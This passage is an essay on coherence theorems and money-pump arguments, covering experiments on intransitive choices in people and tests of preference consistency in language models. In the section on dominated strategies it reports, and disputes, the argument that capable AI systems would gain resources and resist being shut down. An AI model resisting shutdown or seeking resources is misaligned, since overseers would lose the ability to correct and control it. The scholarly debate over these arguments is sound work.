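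Weatherson accepts that the answers should match but rejects the further assumption. The person has zero credence in winning on black and zero in winning on red when considering the stages separately, but 2/3 credence in winning on "red or black" when considering the whole bet. The presentations are equivalent only if credences add up, which is what Maher wants to prove. This is a good reply for someone who rejects the additive law, though Weatherson doesn't endorse the Dempster–Shafer theory himself. It doesn't help the rank-dependent chooser, whose credences are ordinary probabilities but who still violates independence.

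### The claim about dominated strategies

In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. A vulnerability causes a system to lose resources without any benefit. He argued that a system without vulnerabilities must have a utility function and maximise its expected value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, claimed more broadly that a large family of "coherence theorems" all show roughly the same thing. If we can't view an agent's choices as maximising expected utility, the agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. In this debate, a strategy is dominated if it is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Some writers then argued that capable AI systems would avoid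 dominated strategies, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would probably try to gain resources and resist being shut down.

In February 2023 Thornley objected that no theorem supports the claim. He went through the results that people had cited:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over prospects that satisfy four axioms fit expected utility | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
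| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy other axioms fit credences and utilities | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Mentions neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences that violate the laws of probability allow a sure loss | Constrains credences, not preferences |
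| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies are best for some prior | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley also found specific errors in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro ignored completeness, so he treated preferences without cycles as if they had to form a full ranking. Suppose an agent prefers an apple plus a penny to an apple, but can't compare either with an orange. Its preferences contain no cycle, yet no utility function represents them. Omohundro also ignored continuity. He described his argument about risk as a simpler variant of one by the economist Jerry Green, but Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of independence.

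Thornley argues that money pumps aren't coherence theorems because they rely on disputable premises. One such premise is that agents with preferential gaps won't adopt his policy of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down.

### Is the definition too narrow?

One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem as an example. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent has an amount it would pay to switch from the first to the second, which is negative if it must be paid to switch. Suppose also that no series of switches at these prices brings the agent back to where it started with less money. If it would pay $2 to move from world 1 to world 2, and $3 to move from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand at least $5 to move back to world 1, or it would lose money on the round trip. The agent's preferences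 therefore can't form a cycle.

Thornley accepted that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, so the rest of expected utility theory doesn't follow from it. The critic had already noted that the set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley replied that a theorem of the form "if X, then Y" doesn't assume X. For example, we can prove that if James is a bachelor, then he is unmarried, without knowing anything about James. The people who cited coherence theorems had stated the conclusion without its condition.

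The critic conceded that no theorem meets Thornley's definition but called the definition strange. The critic argued that no one can list every condition when putting mathematics into English, so it is unfair to read an informal summary as a claim that there are none. Writers should have drawn attention to completeness, or better still to the assumption that an AI has goals at all, but in the critic's view they had not made the major error Thornley described. Thornley answered that a premise of a well-known argument about AI is false as stated, and that this is what matters, not the word "coherence".

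Thornley seems right about the premise, since many philosophers reject the omitted condition. But the two then agreed on a corrected version that adds only the condition that preferences are complete and transitive. This still isn't enough if a dominated strategy is one whose outcome is never better than another's and sometimes worse. The rank-dependent chooser has complete, transitive preferences, and if it is resolute, it picks the plan with the highest V and sticks to it. A dominated plan always has a lower V than the plan that dominates it, so the chooser never follows one. Yet no utility function fits its preferences over prospects with known chances. To exclude this chooser, a theorem needs a further assumption, such as decision-tree separability or Wald's practice of valuing known chances by their expected utility.

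### Attempts at a precise theorem

Well before Thornley's objection, *Money pumping* tried to prove an exact link between the axioms and exploitation. It distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to its original position before any lottery has been decided, so the trader can repeat it immediately. A weak pump leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus the payments, but some lotteries may have been decided along the way.

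The post assumes that preferences are complete and continuous and don't depend on how someone describes the options. It argues that an agent is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive, and that a transitive agent is immune to weak pumps exactly when it satisfies independence. An addendum explains that violating independence exposes the agent to weak pumps even without continuity. These results apply to agents that accept every trade that looks acceptable at the time. The post notes that an agent that violates independence can foresee the pump and adjust.

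*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to Thornley, considers games in general, without a trader. A player is uncertain about a hidden state. At each turn, the player may receive information about the state and then acts. The game can continue forever. The outcome depends on the state and all the actions, and the player may be unable to compare some outcomes. The post conjectures that every strategy that isn't dominated by another maximises expected utility for some credences and some utilities that respect the player's ranking of outcomes.

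It disproves the conjecture with a game in which the hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, which leaves things as they are, or can name a number by counting up to it one turn at a time. The player loses if they name the hidden number and wins if they name any other.

Refusing isn't dominated, because naming any given number loses in some state. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose losing is 1,000 times as bad as winning is good. The player's credences in infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number must have a credence below 1/1,001. Naming that number has a higher expected utility than refusing. The same argument works however bad losing is, as long as it is only finitely bad.

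A commenter objected that a player who refuses every bet that could possibly be lost is clearly making a mistake. The post's author replied that this objection assumes the player should think in terms of odds, which is part of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove. But the example depends on infinity. According to the post, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games in which only the first action matters. Since a player could name a whole number in a single move, that result must limit the actions available. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

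Another commenter suspected that in a sufficiently complicated world, most undominated strategies would come close to maximising expected utility if the agent's preferences were simple by comparison. The post's author found this unconvincing, partly because there are often infinitely many strategies, and "most" is unclear without a way to measure them. No one in the discussion stated the idea precisely enough to prove it.

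### What rationality requires and what AI systems will do

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. The argument about AI is a prediction that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy them. These claims need different evidence. According to Gustafsson's principle of preferential invulnerability, preferences can be irrational even if no trader ever exploits them. The prediction can't rely on this principle, because losses that never happen put no pressure on developers to change a system.

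An agent can also avoid losses without meeting Gustafsson's standard. If it has preferential gaps and follows Thornley's policy, Gustafsson may still call its preferences irrational, but a trader who announces every offer in advance can't make it pay for something it could have kept for free. Its developers would not need to remove the gaps to prevent such losses.

Ignorance also affects the two claims differently. Thornley sets aside agents that don't know what they will be offered, because we can blame their losses on missing information instead of their preferences. That is reasonable when the question is whether the preferences are rational. But a working system often won't know what it will be offered later, and may lose out whatever its preferences are. In an example from the discussion of the conjecture, a woman turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and refuses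 them because of Thornley's policy. If she can't compare being single with being married, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy, but she may have missed an opportunity.

The prediction also requires a system to have preferences in the relevant sense, and it isn't enough that we can describe the system as if it had them. We can describe a bank machine as a hard-working teller, for example, without expecting it to resist being switched off. The critic who defended coherence theorems agreed that they can't establish that a system has such preferences, and thinks that anyone who uses them to argue that AI is dangerous must separately explain why the system would pursue goals. There may be good reasons to expect that it would, but they would have to come from how people build and use such systems.

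## Incoherence observed in people and language models

Researchers have to infer the preferences of people and language models from their choices, which is difficult because people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Inconsistent answers may come from a slip, a change of taste or the wording of a question, and answers may be consistent only because the questions made consistency easy.

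### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles deliberately. He used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but each probability of winning only as a sector of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. Between a and e, the difference would be too large to overlook, and they would choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

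Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and eight of them leaned towards this pattern. Those eight came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen for money.

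None of the students chose the same way every time. Tversky therefore counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight students violated it, and the violation was significant for five by his statistical test. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

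The students didn't notice that their choices were intransitive. One said he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they weren't. Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, and the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between pairs of college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen passed a similar screening test, and Tversky gave them new profiles based on their earlier answers. About 31% of the triples he checked were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people whose majority preferences were transitive but whose answers sometimes varied. When one student saw his cycles, he said he must have made a mistake, but he also called the rule that produced them a reasonable way to choose.

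Tversky proved that such rules generally lead to cycles. Suppose someone compares two options one feature at a time, gives each difference a weight that depends on its size, and adds up the weights. If the options have three or more features, the person's preferences are sure to be transitive only if the weight is proportional to the size of the difference. The squared regret function, which compares states instead of features, violates this condition.

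### Cycles or changes of mind?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that majority preferences can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and the distances rank the meeting places as follows:

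| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

A person whose ranking of A, B and C changes from day to day may, over many weeks, choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, but her majority choices from the three pairs form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

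Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. If so, the probabilities for any three options must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This holds because anyone who ranks x above y and y above z on a given occasion must also rank x above z. The adviser just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose someone chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time. Their majority preferences would be transitive, but they would break the condition, with a total of 1.1.

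The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time also breaks the condition. This student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But percentages based on 20 choices are imprecise. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the student's choices together, they found that a departure this large could easily occur by chance (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues also report that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's own test. With the correct statistics, only one of the violations Tversky reported was significant.

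They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who made 20 choices for each pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, one had equal expected values, and one had prizes such as coffee and film rentals. Of the resulting 54 tests, two showed significant violations, both by the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce that many. In simulations, the method detected about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, so it was not too weak to find violations.

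These results weaken Tversky's evidence considerably, but they don't show that people have no cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse cycle on the others. They will choose each option half the time in every pair, a result that a mixture of transitive rankings could also produce. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data too. To tell the two kinds of mixture apart, researchers have to look at which choices a person makes together, not only at the percentage for each pair. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes their approach and contrasts it with another way of analysing such data.

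Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six later replications of Tversky's gambling task and find that many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way a simplified version of his model predicts. This doesn't answer the objection about majorities. The experiment in *Predictably intransitive preferences* comes closer, because it accounted for the possibility that people's preferences vary but are always transitive. With lotteries modelled on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, in which each gamble tends to beat the next in a circle, a cycle could still be the most common pattern. Cycles seem to be real but uncommon, and experimenters find them mostly with options designed to cause them.

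### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Experimenters can more easily produce another kind of inconsistency, called a preference reversal. They offer people a choice between a bet with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also ask them for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

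Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. One of their pairs was:

- The safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
- The riskier bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. The economists suspected that people might answer carelessly if nothing was at stake, so they compared hypothetical questions with questions that affected the participants' earnings. People who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% with them. People who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 11% of the time without incentives and 13% with them. Carelessness would not explain why the first reversal was so much more common. Grether and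 Plott concluded that the inconsistency was more than a lack of transitivity, and might mean that people aren't optimising anything.

A trader can exploit someone who acts on both answers. In an interview published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists who studied these reversals, a participant prefers bet B to bet A but values A at 550 points and B at 400. He doesn't want to lower his price for A even when the experimenter presses him, and the experimenter then proposes a money pump. With those values, a trader could sell him A for 550, give him B in exchange for A, and buy B back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

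Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against people who showed preference reversals. After a few losses, the reversals largely disappeared. Market experience can have a similar effect even when no trader targets anyone. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996. Their participants still reversed their preferences the first time they bid in an auction, but after five rounds with immediate feedback, their bids generally agreed with their choices.

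These results suggest that people don't want to keep preferences that cost them money. But they may only have learned to lower their prices to stop a trader, without changing their minds about what the bet is worth.

### When the pricing method causes the reversal

The price someone states for a bet may also differ from what the bet is worth to them. In the usual method, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964, an experimenter asks the person for a minimum selling price and then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they play the bet. An expected utility maximiser does best by stating the bet's true value, but Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that agents who violate independence may do better by stating a different price.

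The rank-dependent chooser shows why. Suppose its utility is proportional to money and it owns a bet that pays $8 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 8 × (1/2)² = $2 to the chooser, so it would rather have a sure $2.50. Now suppose the offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $8. Stating a price s gives the chooser a new lottery that combines the random offer with the coin toss. Its value is

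s(1 − s/16)² + [(8 − s/2)³ − (s/2)³]/192.

This is highest when s is about $3.06. The chooser would state a price of $2.50 for the sure $2.50, since any other price could only make it worse off. It therefore prefers the sure money but puts a higher price on the bet, even though it ranks all prospects in a single, transitive order. It seems inconsistent because the pricing method gives it a different lottery from the one the experimenter wants to measure.

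This can't be the main explanation for people's reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, report results that conflict with regret theory and with theories that give up independence. They argue that people give more weight to prizes when they set prices than when they choose, because prizes and prices are both sums of money. The $16 prize would then raise the price people set for the riskier bet without making them choose it. Collins and James combine this kind of response-method effect with random variation in people's choices.

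If Tversky and colleagues are right, people work out an answer when asked, and the question affects the answer, so they don't have one stable preference that both methods reveal. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour with a single ranking, but it is a different fault from the cycles that money-pump arguments are used to criticise.

### Two reasonable choices that combine badly

In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions, which they described as happening at the same time:

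| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain $240: 84% chose this | 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing: 16% |
| Second | Lose $750: 13% | 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing: 87% |

Altogether, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. The combinations are:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
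| Sure gain and risky loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The rarely chosen combination is $10 better at both levels, so it stochastically dominates the popular one. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 other people a direct choice between the two combinations, all chose the better one.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in a laboratory, and 28% of the participants chose a dominated combination. The proportions were higher in a representative survey with large hypothetical stakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly, which means they consider each decision separately instead of looking at the combined result.

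They also proved that someone who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent decisions, unless their willingness to take a gamble never depends on how much money they already have. The result applies even to people who maximise expected utility within each decision. People who bracket narrowly may still rank all the combinations correctly when they see them, as the 86 people did. The experiment shows that people can choose a dominated combination without preferring it.

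### Measuring inconsistency in purchases

Economists can also look for incoherence in what people buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost less, this suggests that they prefer the first. The purchases are inconsistent if the preferences they suggest form a cycle.

Suppose a shopper buys two goods on two occasions:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
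|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 of the first good, 2 of the second | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 of the first good, 1 of the second | 5 | 4 |

Each time, the shopper passed up the other bundle although it was cheaper. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain this, because each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

The money pump index, which the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much money such inconsistency could cost. A trader could buy each bundle when it costs 4 and sell it to the shopper when the shopper pays 5 for it, making 2 in total. The shopper spends 10, so the index is 2/10, or 20%. Even without a trader, the shopper wastes 2, because buying each bundle on the other occasion would have cost 8 in total.

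An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on how much waste we have to allow before the inconsistency disappears. We count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other bundle would have cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction that removes every cycle. Here it is 0.8, because the shopper spent 5 and the other bundle would have cost 4, which is not less than 80% of 5. An index of 1 means the purchases are consistent.

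The two measures can give quite different results because Afriat's index depends only on the smallest allowance for waste that breaks the cycle. If the other bundle had cost 4 on the first occasion but 4.90 on the second, the shopper could have saved 1.10 out of 10, so the money pump index would be 11%. But Afriat's index would be 0.98, since allowing just over 2% waste removes the second comparison and breaks the cycle.

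Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to records of households' food purchases. They found many violations, but most were not severe. In an experiment published in 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues had 1,182 Dutch adults each make 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Participants' scores on Afriat's index averaged 0.881, some way from perfect consistency. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, though this doesn't show that consistency made people richer.

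Household records are hard to interpret because tastes change. If the first good is soup and the second is ice cream, the shopper in the example may buy more soup in winter and more ice cream in summer, when each costs more. People also stock up, and records contain mistakes. Hammond (2012) notes that experiments suit these tests better, because the experimenter sets the prices and incomes and can largely rule out changes of taste. Recording errors are also unlikely to explain incoherent choices in an experiment.

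Even a perfect score may mean little, because random choices can also be consistent. Suppose someone has 5 to spend at each pair of prices in the table and picks a random point on each budget line. Their purchases are inconsistent only if they buy less than 5/3 of the cheaper good both times. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so they would pass eight times out of nine. If prices stayed the same and only the budget grew, they would always pass. Passing by luck is much harder with Choi and colleagues' 25 choices than with two.

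### Do language models have a utility function?

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times in separate conversations, so no answer affects the next. This removes the effects of memory and learning that complicate experiments on people, but the wording of the question can still affect the answer.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model pairs of descriptions and asked which it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

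To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

For instance, if two outcomes have means that differ by 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher mean about 92% of the time. The researchers chose the values of μ and σ that best matched the answers, then checked how well those values predicted the model's preferences. They report that the fit improved as models grew larger. The probability that three randomly sampled outcomes formed a cycle also fell, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were decided by a coin flip.

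This is good evidence that the large models weren't answering at random, but weaker evidence that they would avoid cycles in harder cases. Tversky had to make his gambles very similar to get people to choose in cycles. Outcomes as different as a parrot and a change in the law may be easy to rank consistently.

Pooling the two orders also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" will choose x over y in one order and y over x in the other, and the pooled result will look like indifference. Pooling is a sensible way to measure an overall ranking, but a good fit doesn't rule out sensitivity to the order of the options.

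The study's measure of completeness has a similar limitation. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, and took this as a sign of emerging completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" can also hide a preferential gap. To find gaps, a researcher would have to check whether slightly improving one option changes the answer, as with the apple and the penny.

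### Portfolios and irrelevant features

Buchanan and Foster (2026) directly tested twelve models for sensitivity to order in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They described investments by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. A typical question offered a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step.

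This allowed the researchers to observe something they can't observe in people. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score for each possible one. If the scores for options A and B are u_A and u_B, the odds of choosing A over B are

exp((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is. The scores thus work like utilities with some noise added. Buchanan and Foster read them directly from models whose developers release their internal workings, and estimated them from repeated answers for proprietary models.

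The models did very well when the economic content of the options changed. Their choices were transitive or nearly transitive, they rejected investments with a lower return and more risk, and they responded smoothly to small changes in return or risk. Every model was risk-averse, but some were much more risk-averse than others, so they would choose different portfolios from the same menu.

The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Moving an investment to a different position could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose A's score is 1 point above B's, and adding a bad third option reduces the gap to 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the odds of choosing A over B fall from about 2.7 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. A is still ahead, but if the gap had been only 0.2, the same 0.5 drop would have put B ahead. Buchanan and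 Foster likewise found that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable but the strength of their preferences changed, which affected the choice only when the options were close.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about models used as agents, because a model that must answer with one token can't reason in writing first. Buchanan and Foster compare its answers to quick, intuitive human judgements. An agent that works through a decision at length might be less sensitive to position, or might introduce new inconsistencies.

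Tests that describe investments only by return and risk also miss some mistakes. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payoff minus its standard deviation. This rule is transitive and always favours higher returns and lower risk. But a free 10% chance of $10 has an average of $1 and a standard deviation of $3, so the agent would value it at −$2 and turn it down. The free gamble statewise dominates doing nothing, so an agent could pass the tests for transitivity and for return and risk but still prefer a dominated option when shown the actual prizes.

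### Prices that don't add up

A person or model can rank options consistently but still value them inconsistently in money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a person wanted and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. An item question asked for the most the person would pay for one item. An offer question gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

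For example, suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. The morning flight costs $350 and the evening flight $280, so the person would gain $50 from the first and $20 from the second. A $30 discount should therefore make the evening flight equally attractive. If the model instead answers that it would take a $70 discount, no single set of values fits all its answers, even though both methods rank the morning flight first.

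Ford and colleagues fitted a single set of values to all of a model's average answers and measured how far the answers differed from the fit. They also compared each direct answer with the sum of answers along a chain, since the difference between flights 1 and 3 should equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. They found large inconsistencies across the models, especially between the two kinds of question. Because they averaged repeated answers, random variation can't account for the disagreement. The mismatch resembles people's preference reversals, in which asking for a price and asking for a comparison also give different results.

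The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. This may not hold for someone to whom money matters more as it runs short, and that person could give answers that don't add up without being irrational. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, so their inconsistency is a fault in their judgements about that person and doesn't show what the models prefer. Even consistent answers could be wrong about the person. But if a program fits one utility function to inconsistent answers and then buys a flight, the flight it chooses will depend on which kind of question it asked. This is the practical problem that concerns Ford and colleagues.

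This result doesn't contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model can rank almost all outcomes in a consistent order while giving amounts that no utility function in dollars can reproduce. The studies also used different models and questions, so neither shows whether language models in general are coherent.

### Tests that the rank-dependent chooser passes

Many of these tests would not distinguish the rank-dependent chooser from an expected utility maximiser. Suppose both have utility proportional to money. The rank-dependent chooser values each of Tversky's gambles at the prize times the square of the chance of winning it, which gives 0.43, 0.53, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.84 for a to e. The expected values also rise from a to e, so the two would make the same choice in all ten pairs, however often Tversky repeated them.

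The chooser would also get a perfect score of 1 on Afriat's index in the Dutch experiment. If the two accounts are equally likely to pay, it values a division of the budget at three quarters of the smaller amount plus one quarter of the larger. It would buy equal amounts in the two accounts unless one cost more than three times as much as the other, in which case it would spend the whole budget on the cheaper one. Its purchases would always be consistent because it maximises the same quantity each time.

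An expected utility maximiser with utility proportional to money would put everything into the cheaper account whenever the prices differed. An experimenter could therefore tell the two agents apart from their choices, but not from the consistency index, which only tests whether some ranking of the divisions fits those choices. To test independence, the experimenter has to change only a part that the options share and see whether the choice changes, as Allais did.
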